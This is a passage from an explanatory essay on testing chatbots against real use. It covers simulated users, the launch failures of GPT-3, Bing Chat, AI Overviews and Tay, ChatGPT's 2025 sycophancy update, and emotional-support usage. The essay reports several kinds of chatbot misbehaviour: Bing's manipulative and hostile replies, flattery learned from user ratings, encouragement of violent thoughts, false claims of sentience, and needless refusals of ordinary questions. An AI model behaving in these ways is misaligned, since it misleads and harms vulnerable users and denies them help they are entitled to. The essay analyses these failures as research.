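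A score of 0 means the two sets have the same mix, and 100 means they have nothing in common. On feedback, GPT-4o-mini scored 45, while UserLM, a model trained on users' messages, scored 7. However, some of the real conversations came from WildChat, which was also UserLM's training data. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, given a detailed character to play, wrote 2,102. Most of the simulated users also disclosed more about themselves than real users did and were easier to please, so an assistant tested on them may look better than it is.

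Matching the averages doesn't make each conversation believable. Gul and colleagues therefore trained detectors to tell real users from simulated ones, then used the detectors to train a new simulator, UserLM-2.0. They counted a simulated conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the task, ended properly, avoided basic faults such as copying out its instructions, and was classified as real by at least one of three detectors. 46% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 80% of real ones. On the most complicated tasks, 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real ones.

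Fooling one detector out of three is a generous standard. The strictest detector gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9% chance of being real, compared with 96% for real ones. The simulator was also trained on WildChat chats, so it hasn't been trained on how users inspect files or supervise an agent.

A simulator can stay in character without behaving like a real person. In an automatic audit of PersonaChatBench, about 96% of conversations in five subject areas followed the assigned character and facts. Deng and colleagues say this doesn't show that real people would behave the same way.

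Anyone testing an assistant with simulated users most needs to know whether they predict the results that real users get. Bean and colleagues checked this by replacing their participants with GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did. They were also too consistent, choosing the right course of action either every time or never for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their results only weakly predicted the scenarios in which people would choose the right course of action, and did not predict those in which people would name a relevant condition.

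### Why researchers use them anyway

Researchers simulate users partly because it costs less than paying real ones. Laban and colleagues spent about $5,000 on more than 200,000 simulated conversations, or roughly 2.5 cents each. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, which comes to about £1.20 for each of the 2,400 answers collected, before other expenses. Simulated users can also test an unreleased model overnight, and nobody is harmed if it gives dangerous advice.

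Simulated users also let researchers change one thing at a time. A real person couldn't bring the same problem to 20 assistants, forget each conversation, and then do it again in a different mood. Deng and colleagues could do something close to this. On the same 132 customer service tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 95% of the time with simulated users who doubted themselves and 72% of the time with those who asked for reasons. Each simulated character combined several traits, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of them, but an average over all users would have hidden it.

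Simulated users are better for finding an assistant's faults than for showing that it is ready. An assistant that fails with a polite user who supplies every fact will probably struggle with people who don't, but success with such a user is much weaker evidence that it will do well with real people. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were unrealistic but would still have given a useful warning. Success at naming a relevant condition fell from 95% for the models alone to 61% with simulated patients, though only the test with people showed that it would fall below 35%.

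## Play, provocation and misuse that makers did not foresee

The simulated users in those experiments all wanted help with a task. Real users sometimes want to amuse themselves or see what an assistant will do when they push it, and a few want to use it against other people. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google each prepared for some of this before a major launch and later published an account of what it had missed.

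### GPT-3's interface

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, it was particularly worried about influence operations, in which a government or other group secretly tries to sway public opinion. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says the company at first aimed its customer rules and misuse detection at risks such as misleading political content. In earlier operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output.

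OpenAI went on to stop hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some wrote spam for dubious medical products, and others role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI says it hadn't anticipated some kinds of misuse, and had thought of others but not expected them to be so common. A company that underestimates how common a known kind of misuse will be puts its effort into the wrong risks.

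The length limit did little because most of this misuse doesn't need long texts. If the limit is 300 words, for example, someone who wants a 1,200-word fake news article can ask for it in four parts and join them. Someone who wants 100 approving comments to post under an existing article needs about 25 words for each, and never reaches the limit. An advertisement for a miracle pill is just as short. After a pilot in which a few customers could generate longer texts, OpenAI concluded that the limits had little effect on violations of its policies. It came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk. OpenAI also capped how much each customer could generate in total, which would slow down both the article and the comments.

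OpenAI then built classifiers to detect erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, and also used them to filter the training data for later models. It wrote new tests because public benchmarks often used multiple-choice questions or wording unlike real requests. It admits that it was slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

The post gives no rates, so the hundreds of cases could be a large or a tiny share of GPT-3's customers. They are also only the cases OpenAI caught. Disinformation may have been more common than they suggest, because a competent influence operation is designed to look like ordinary marketing and is harder to recognise than crude spam.

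### Bing Chat

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. The announcement suggested using the chatbot to plan a trip, choose a television, find a substitute for the eggs in a cake or write an email. One sample question was whether a particular Ikea sofa would fit into a Honda Odyssey. The harms mentioned in the announcement included misinformation and discriminatory content.

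Microsoft had done a lot of testing. The company began working with OpenAI in late summer 2022 to provoke harmful answers from GPT-4, the underlying model, according to its April 2023 account, *The new Bing*. To measure how often Bing misbehaved, experts wrote templates for conversations that could lead to various types of harmful content. A program then played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results. The templates covered only the types of harm the experts had thought of.

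A week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that people were using the chat for "social entertainment", which it described as "something we didn’t fully envision". Some sessions had lasted two hours. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing's replies could become repetitive or take on a tone that Microsoft hadn't intended. Microsoft said this was likely because the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. It added that the copying took a lot of prompting, so most people wouldn't run into it.

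The most famous session fits this explanation. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes two hours in which Roose, a New York Times columnist, deliberately tested Bing's limits. Roose introduced Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that people hide, and encouraged the chatbot to describe its own. Bing wrote about wanting to be free and alive. Later it called itself Sydney, which was Microsoft's internal code name for it. It also declared its love for Roose and insisted that Roose's marriage was unhappy. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love.

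Other failures occurred without provocation. Willison describes a conversation in which someone asked where the new Avatar film was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet and would be released on 16 December 2022, but also confirmed that the current date was 12 February 2023. The error came within the first few questions, so the length of the session can't explain it.

Microsoft dealt with the long sessions first, limiting users on 17 February to five turns per conversation and 50 per day. In the announcement, another post headed *The new Bing & Edge*, it said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But Microsoft later announced that Bing had reached 100 million chats, 1% of which would be one million.

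Users asked for longer conversations, and the limits rose quickly. Four days later, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* announced an increase to six turns per conversation and 60 per day. The limits reached 10 and 120 on 8 March, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023), and then 15 and 150, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*. After 24 March, Microsoft raised them again, to 20 and 200. Conversations could then run past the 15 questions at which the trouble had begun, so by then Microsoft must have been relying on other changes to control Bing's replies.

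Bing began to end conversations when people asked about its feelings or about Sydney, an early example of a limit on topics. Microsoft also let users choose between shorter, more precise answers and longer, more creative ones. Around early March, it loosened some behaviour that had "unnecessarily constrained responses" or made them seem defensive. The first limits had also inconvenienced ordinary users. Someone planning a holiday, a use suggested in the launch announcement, had to start again after the fifth question.

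A GeekWire reporter who used the new Bing every day argued that stories about unusual conversations risked obscuring a real improvement in search. Microsoft's early feedback partly supports this, since 71% of ratings for Bing's answers were positive. But an average rating is a poor measure of rare failures, because a chatbot could please nearly everyone who asked it about products and still alarm the few people who talked to it for hours.

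### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google released AI Overviews, which use a language model to summarize search results, to everyone in the United States. It designed them for complex questions that might otherwise take several searches. *AI Overviews*, Google's account of what went wrong, says the company had tested them before launch with deliberate attacks, samples of typical queries and a share of live search traffic.

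People soon began sharing strange answers from Google's search summaries on social media. When one person asked "How many rocks should I eat?", the summary took its answer from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Another summary used a suggestion from a discussion forum and recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google says practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before, and that some people seemed to be writing nonsensical queries to produce errors. Others faked screenshots, including some showing dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy, which Google says its system never gave.

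Google attributed the answer about rocks to a "data void", a subject on which the web contains very little good information. It had built AI Overviews to show only information that top search results supported. This should stop a model from inventing things, but not from repeating a joke that is the top result. The tests on typical queries could hardly have revealed this problem, because almost nobody asks such a question.

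Google made more than a dozen changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical queries, so that they would not get a summary, and limited the use of satire. It relied less on users' posts where these could give misleading advice, and tightened the rules for health questions. It aimed these changes at broad groups of queries, including ones it had not seen yet, because correcting only the rocks answer would not have fixed answers based on other jokes.

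However, some of the bad answers were to sensible questions. Value the Markets' *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral* describes an AI researcher who asked how many Muslims had been president of the United States. The summary named Barack Obama, repeating a conspiracy theory that reporters had debunked long before, even though there was plenty of good information on the subject. Google's answer about edible puffball mushrooms was "more or less correct", according to a woman quoted in the report, but it told people to look for solid white flesh, which many potentially deadly lookalikes also have.

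Google also reported that AI Overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries. That figure covers only harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden content, so it doesn't show how often the summaries were wrong. On accuracy, Google says only that AI Overviews did about as well in its tests as featured snippets, the extracts from web pages that it already showed above some search results.

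### Why people provoke a chatbot

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who had tried to make language models misbehave, to find out why they did it. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached people who were most active in online discussions of the subject, then asked them to suggest others. The group included security testers, academics, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm.

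Most participants in *Summon a demon and bind it*, a study of people who test the limits of language models, did so in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One asked for a fight between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and Marvel's Drax. The model would only write a scene in which the characters discussed their feelings, which the participant enjoyed more than a fight. Many participants also worried about the harm these models could do, and some wanted to show that safeguards were weaker than developers claimed. For others, testing models was part of their job or a way to get one. Many liked the attention their discoveries got online.

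The same people also used the models in ordinary ways, such as looking for a recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries. Inie and colleagues found that the line between intended use and provocation was often unclear. A maker who sorts users into normal people and attackers will therefore misclassify many of them at least some of the time.

A user's motive also doesn't determine how much harm results. Someone who goads a private chatbot for twenty messages until it produces an insult is unlikely to be very upset by it. If a user tricks a social media bot into insulting other people, those people suffer even if the user meant it as a joke. A user can also get a terrible answer without trying to provoke one. One participant testing a counselling model described some ordinary problems and got a reply suggesting suicide.

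Journalists have another motive, which is to find failures and report them to the public. Roose acknowledged that most people would use Bing for things like homework and shopping. Very few chatbot conversations involve a newspaper columnist, but one that does can affect a company's reputation more than a million ordinary ones. In a conversation log, Roose's questions about Bing's secret desires might look just like those of a bored teenager or a lonely person who had started to believe the answers.

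The interviews can't show how common malicious use is. The participants described their own motives and were unlikely to confess to a crime. The researchers also deliberately studied people who shared their results in public, and a fraudster who found a useful trick would have good reason to keep it secret.

WildChat's toxicity figures give some idea of the numbers. Most of the user messages that OpenAI's filter flagged were sexual, and leaving those out gives a much smaller share for everything else, including harassment, hatred and violence:

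6.05% × (1 − 0.885) = 0.7%

That is about 18,000 of the collection's 2.6 million user messages. But a filter detects content rather than intentions, so it may flag a murder scene in a novel and miss a polite request for help writing to pensioners about a fake investment. Most of the sexual messages were probably for entertainment, although sexual material about real people or children can do serious harm. The share of users who meant harm could therefore be higher or lower than 0.7%.

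People share the methods they find for getting around models' safeguards, so a method that one person discovers for fun can reach others who want to use it maliciously. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the attempts in WildChat to get around safeguards were exact copies of text circulating online. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had received a complaint about publicising such methods.

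Makers can still change how a model responds to requests they can't prevent. In WildChat, the chatbot's replies were toxic more often than users' messages were in April and May 2023. This reversed after June, and the share of toxic replies kept falling. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change mainly to OpenAI's 27 June update to its models.

### Could the makers have known?

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all argue that they could learn some of these things only by releasing their products. OpenAI says it couldn't have gained its insights "without the experience of real-world deployment". Google says there is "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that conversations like theirs revealed things that would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

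Microsoft had a similar failure seven years before Bing Chat. On 23 March 2016 it released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote. In a pitch quoted by Fortune (2016), Microsoft promised "casual and playful conversation". Users taught Tay to produce racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down in less than 24 hours. The company said that it had built filters, tested Tay with diverse groups of users and stress-tested it, but that a group of people had exploited a weakness in a coordinated attack.

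Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) reject that defence in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They argue that any software that learns from the public has this weakness, so even developers who couldn't predict the particular attack should have expected Tay to behave in unplanned ways. They had warned about such software in 2008 and 2011. They also argue that if Microsoft's staff had monitored Tay properly, the public would have seen none of the offensive messages. That would have required someone to approve each message before it appeared, which would have been slow for a chatbot.

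Their warnings were general. In 2011 they wrote that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable", which would be an objection to almost any chatbot that learns. A company can't do much with a warning that applies equally to every version of its product, and after a disaster it is easy to find someone who predicted it.

But there were also much more specific warnings. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes how a few people had flooded an earlier online chatbot game with racist messages. Its creator at least partly solved the problem by removing the slurs. In 2015, Coca-Cola ran a campaign that turned unkind tweets into cute pictures. In response, the website Gawker built a bot that tweeted passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Fortune reported that Tay repeated what other users had written and apparently had no filter for particular racist words. The technology expert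 Azeem Azhar pointed out that a list of blocked words would not have been hard to make.

A writer for Prospect guessed that most of the people who corrupted Tay had no political aim, and compared them to people who teach someone else's parrot to swear. Microsoft couldn't have known who would do it or what they would write, but it could have expected somebody to try, and easy precautions were available.

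Bing Chat is a less clear case. Scott has described Tay as a turning point that made Microsoft work on these problems, and Bing differed from Tay in that its odd replies came from the model and the current conversation, not from what other users had taught it. However, Microsoft had been testing an earlier chatbot called Sydney in India since late 2020. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. The user said that Sydney had become rude after being compared to a robot and, when threatened with a report, had replied "You are alone and powerless." Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they closely resembled what other people saw in February 2023.

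Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports that the company had spent months trying to fix such responses. If so, Bing's hostile tone is unlikely to have surprised the people working on it, although they may have thought they had solved the problem. The complaint from India came from a real user, so it doesn't strictly contradict Scott's claim about the lab, but it does show that Microsoft could discover the problem without a worldwide launch.

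Microsoft said its internal testing would not typically involve conversations as long as Roose's, but it could have paid people to talk to Bing for two hours about whatever they liked. These testers probably would not have led Bing to declare its love for a married columnist, but they might well have noticed that its tone changed in long sessions. ELIZA's users had already shown in the 1960s that people will talk to a program about much more than its maker planned.

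For GPT-3, the companies' argument is stronger. People had received emails advertising dubious medicines for decades, so OpenAI could have included medical spam in its list of risks. But it could not have worked out by reasoning alone how common such spam would be compared with political disinformation, because that depended on who signed up and what they found profitable.

The failures of AI Overviews were partly foreseeable. No tester could have listed every absurd question, but "data void" was already a familiar term for a problem that Google says also affects other search features. Before the launch, Google's staff could have collected a few hundred satirical articles and asked the questions that those articles pretended to answer. They could have done this without involving the public, and it might have caught the advice to eat rocks.

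A company can also learn from users before it releases a product to everyone. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 to a private group of customers, and Microsoft limited Bing's preview to people from a waiting list, although that list included journalists and covered more than 169 countries. A small release helps only if the people who can change the product see the complaints in time. The user in India reported Sydney's behaviour on a forum three months before the data specialist Ben Schmidt drew attention to the complaint. According to Schmidt, Microsoft's representative on the forum did not seem to understand what it was about.

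## Personal advice and emotional support

Failures in personal advice are harder to notice than Bing's hostility or a recipe that included glue, because someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their husband isn't provoking or misusing it and may be happy with a bad answer. OpenAI missed such a failure in April 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter users and agree with them.

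### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time, and OpenAI regularly retrained the model to improve its personality and helpfulness. This training included reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and OpenAI's systems score them, then adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

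OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's main post-mortem, explains that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The new signal and other changes, including some to memory and training data, had each looked like an improvement, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

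The update then did well in most of OpenAI's checks. Its scores on fixed sets of test questions, including those about behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, and the small group seemed to like it. The safety tests included questions about suicide and health, but mostly checked for harm a malicious user could do.

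Some of the staff who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but hadn't told these testers to look for it, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. It also had no required pre-release test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good quantitative results than to the concerns of a few testers, and released it.

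The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. The model flattered people and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said that personal advice "wasn't a primary focus" at the time and that it had seen much less of this use even a year earlier. Its tests did not focus on personal advice either. For example, a user might write that their sister forgot their birthday again and that they are never speaking to her again. A reply that encourages this decision could pass tests for factual errors and forbidden content, because it contains neither.

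User ratings can even count such an answer as a success. Suppose 3% of conversations ask for personal advice, and flattery raises the approval rate in those conversations from 80% to 90%. The overall approval rate then rises by 0.3 percentage points:

0.03 × (90% − 80%) = 0.3 points

An A/B test would show a tiny improvement even if the advice had become much worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from the week of the rollback, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

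OpenAI's researchers already knew about the problem before the update. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues had built 25 classifiers to detect emotional cues and run them on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They also cited evidence that a model may use flattery to win better ratings. But OpenAI says its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its release process. After the update, it added tests for sycophancy to that process and promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B results looked good.

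### How common is emotional use?

In 2025 *Harvard Business Review* published a ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders of what people use generative AI for. "Therapy/companionship" came first, up from second the year before. According to *The Most Human Thing About Artificial Intelligence*, it came first again in 2026, ahead of troubleshooting and "fun and nonsense".

The companies' logs give a very different impression. Chatterji and colleagues sorted ChatGPT messages by topic, and UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* summarises their results. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) searched about 4.5 million conversations for "affective" ones, in which people seek advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic role-play because of an emotional or psychological need. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for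 personal guidance* (2026) counted conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,028 people in Britain about any use of AI for emotional purposes.

| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
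| Affective conversations with Claude, 2025 | 2.9% |
| Claude conversations seeking personal guidance, 2026 | about 6% |
| ChatGPT messages that mainly express something, including play | 11% |
| People in the UK survey who use AI for emotional purposes every week | 8% |
| People in the UK survey who did so in the past year | 33% |

The two Claude figures measure different things, so they don't show that emotional use doubled. The later study included questions about jobs, money and health, even when the user wasn't upset, and counted each user only once. Relationships made up 12% of its guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of the whole sample. The earlier study left out requests for stories and dialogues, and role-play with fewer than four messages from the user. It found that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

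As with health, counting people gives a higher figure for emotional support than counting messages. If 100 people each send 20 messages a week, and eight of them use five of those messages to discuss their feelings, 8% of the people use the assistant for emotional support, but only 2% of the messages (40 of 2,000) are about it.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship also depend on how the question is worded. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the chatbot in their own words. Of the conversations shared by participants who said they mainly wanted entertainment, 79% included romantic exploration. The participants were not typical users of a general assistant.

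Experts selected the uses in the *Harvard Business Review* ranking mainly from Reddit discussions, and each use got one score out of ten for reach and another for usefulness, according to Zao-Sanders's own report, which is quoted in the blog post *Therapy/Companionship is currently the top use of generative AI* (2025). The ranking therefore did not count how often people used AI for each purpose. People are more likely to start a discussion about a chatbot that helped them grieve than about one that shortened an email. Of the four user comments that the blog post reproduces under therapy and companionship, only one describes the writer's own use. Two of the others are about what lonely people might do in the future.

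The ranking covers companion apps, which the ChatGPT and Claude studies leave out. One of them, Replika, reported more than 40 million users in 2025. Emotional use may therefore make up a larger share of all generative AI use than of ChatGPT use. For general assistants, the logs are much better evidence than the ranking. Differences in definition explain most of the gaps between the figures in the table, but even the broadest ChatGPT count, at 11%, is well below the share for writing or practical guidance. In the Rutgers panel, about 4.4% of conversations involved emotional support.

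### Small shares and large numbers

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated how many users show possible signs of a crisis or of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The last column below applies its percentages to the 700 million weekly users that OpenAI had reported shortly before:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
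|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 490,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,050,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,050,000 |

The suicide figure for messages uses a wider definition that includes indirect signs of suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. The signs are not diagnoses, and the figures don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's mental health better or worse.

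These estimates are also uncertain because, as OpenAI says, it is hard to measure something so rare. Suppose 1,500 out of a million users are planning suicide. A classifier that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others will flag 1,200 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The estimate would be 0.22% instead of 0.15%, and almost half the people flagged would not be planning suicide.

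Even if the true numbers were half as large, they would matter. At the rate in the table, about 1.3 million of the 2.6 billion messages sent to ChatGPT each day would show signs of suicidal thoughts. If ChatGPT answered 99% of those well, it would still give 13,000 bad answers a day. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, so a small A/B test might include very few of the people most affected.

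### Long conversations

Many of these people talk to a chatbot for a long time. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules. A test of one worrying message and one reply would miss this.

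In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

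Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Safeguards could be weakening as conversations go on, but people may also keep talking because the chatbot says it loves them. Moore and colleagues chose these users because they had been harmed, so the percentages can't be applied to ordinary conversations. Anthropic saw a milder version of this pattern across Claude's users, where long counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship.

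A long conversation also gives people time to hint at a problem without stating it. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that models tended to respond well to explicit mentions of a crisis, but often missed the risk in indirect questions and gave neutral answers or even instructions. Someone who mentions losing their job and later asks about the height of a bridge may never use a word that a simple filter would catch.

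### What the companies changed

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models that reason before they answer, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The company introduced parental controls the same month. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, who wrote ideal answers and rated the model's replies.

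OpenAI estimated that, in real use, the update made answers that fell short of the company's guidelines 65% less common for suicide and severe mental illness, and about 80% less common for emotional reliance. On difficult test conversations, the share of answers that met the guidelines rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and similar problems. OpenAI wrote the guidelines, trained the model to follow them and then measured whether it did, so the value of these gains depends on whether the guidelines are right.

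In a partly separate check, the clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, so a qualified psychologist would have accepted some of the answers that OpenAI counts as failures.

OpenAI also reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) suggests that the problem was not solved. It describes further training and "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in a later conversation. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. OpenAI gives no starting figure, but a score can't rise above 100%, so the older version must have failed at least a third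 of these tests:

100% ÷ 1.5 = 66.7%

In tests where the warning signs were spread over several conversations, ChatGPT's safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to other people. These tests must have been harder than October's, because a score of 95% leaves no room for gains that large. The gains come from cases that OpenAI designed to be difficult, and they don't measure how often ChatGPT still fails in real ones.

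In a 2026 study, Anthropic used a classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where users sought guidance from Claude. It appeared in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude often agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Users argued with Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users argued and 9% of those where they didn't.

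Arguing can't be the main cause, however. If it had the same effect on every subject, the rate for relationships would be about 11%:

0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% = 10.9%

Most of the remaining difference may come from the one-sided stories. Anthropic trained its next models on invented relationship problems that included both arguing and a lot of one-sided detail. It then had them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, as if they had written the earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this came from the new training, because many other things changed between the two models.

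### Do safer assistants become colder?

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 of the posts. In about 27% of them, the writer expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and in 13% the writer described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many people were also angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what upset the protesters but not how many users agreed with them.

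In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether newer models really were less empathetic. They sent the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotional scenarios, and scored 2,100 replies with their own automated tool. Empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.7 to 8.8 out of 10. Scores for recognising a crisis rose from 8.4 for GPT-4o to 9.2 for GPT-5-mini. In a scenario about a child who self-harms, GPT-4o's crisis recognition score was only 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

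GPT-5-mini did slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice because it was more willing to give advice, not because it withheld help. But the protesters may still have noticed a real difference. Half of the empathy scores were 9 or higher, which leaves little room for a difference to show, and a reply can acknowledge someone's feelings in a voice they dislike. GPT-5-mini was also not the main model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

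There is better evidence that outright refusals can hurt. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One man told a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor, and he felt "infantilized". A woman with a disability was afraid that calling a crisis line could bring the police to her door. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital, was angry when ChatGPT told him to get help but later thought it had been right.

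People also turn to chatbots when other help is hard to get. Some told Claude that they couldn't afford a professional, and a respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) chose ChatGPT in a crisis because it "took the least amount of effort". *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026), several of whose authors work or worked for Microsoft, argues that a chatbot that refuses to engage in order to avoid liability misses a chance to help someone in urgent need. A test that marks every refusal as safe therefore leaves out the harm a refusal can do, though none of this shows that a chatbot's help is good enough to rely on.

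An assistant can be made safer without refusing more often. Several of Tang and colleagues' interviewees wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before turning them away, and professionals described judging suicide risk by asking about plans and means. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without its safety summaries. That result is reassuring for most users, but it has the same weakness as the A/B test of April 2025, because an average over everyday chats gives very little information about the few people whose answers the summaries are meant to change.

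When users are asked for feedback may also matter. On a 7-point scale where 4 is neutral, participants in Tang and colleagues' survey rated the effects of refusals at 3.5 in the first few hours and 4.1 over the following days or months. The difference is small, and participants were mostly judging written scenarios. But if people come to see a refusal as more helpful after they have calmed down, an immediate thumbs-down will make it look worse than it was.

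## Building evaluations from real requests

OpenAI's checks missed ChatGPT's sycophancy partly because they didn't focus on the personal problems people were bringing to it. Developers can narrow this kind of gap by building tests from real requests. That changes which questions a test contains and how much each kind counts towards the result.

A benchmark's overall score is a weighted average, calculated like the library's failure rate:

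overall score = Σ (share of each kind of request × score on that kind)

Question answering and classification made up about 67% of the public datasets from Hugging Face, but only about 18% of requests from GPT-3's early customers. A model that scores 90 on those two tasks and 60 on everything else would average about 80 if tasks were weighted by their share of the datasets, but about 65 if they were weighted by their share of customer requests.

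public datasets: 0.67 × 90 + 0.33 × 60 = 80

customers' requests: 0.18 × 90 + 0.82 × 60 = 65

The mix of tasks can also decide which of two models scores higher. Suppose a second model scores 80 on question answering and classification and 70 on everything else. It would score 77 to the first model's 80 with the datasets' mix, but 72 to the first model's 65 with the customers' mix.

The choice of cases can also change scores on real benchmarks. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the urgency of medical problems, using cases from several sources. Leaving out one source at a time changed individual models' scores by up to 13.5 points, and leaving out one source, PMR-Reddit, moved GPT-5-mini from third place to eighth. The rest of the ranking was fairly stable, so the choice of cases affected the scores more than the order.

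The proportions of easy and hard questions also act as weights. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proposes measuring how many questions would have to become easier or harder, and by how much, to match the intended mix. Someone still has to choose that mix, and conversation logs are the obvious source.

### From a million conversations to a thousand tasks

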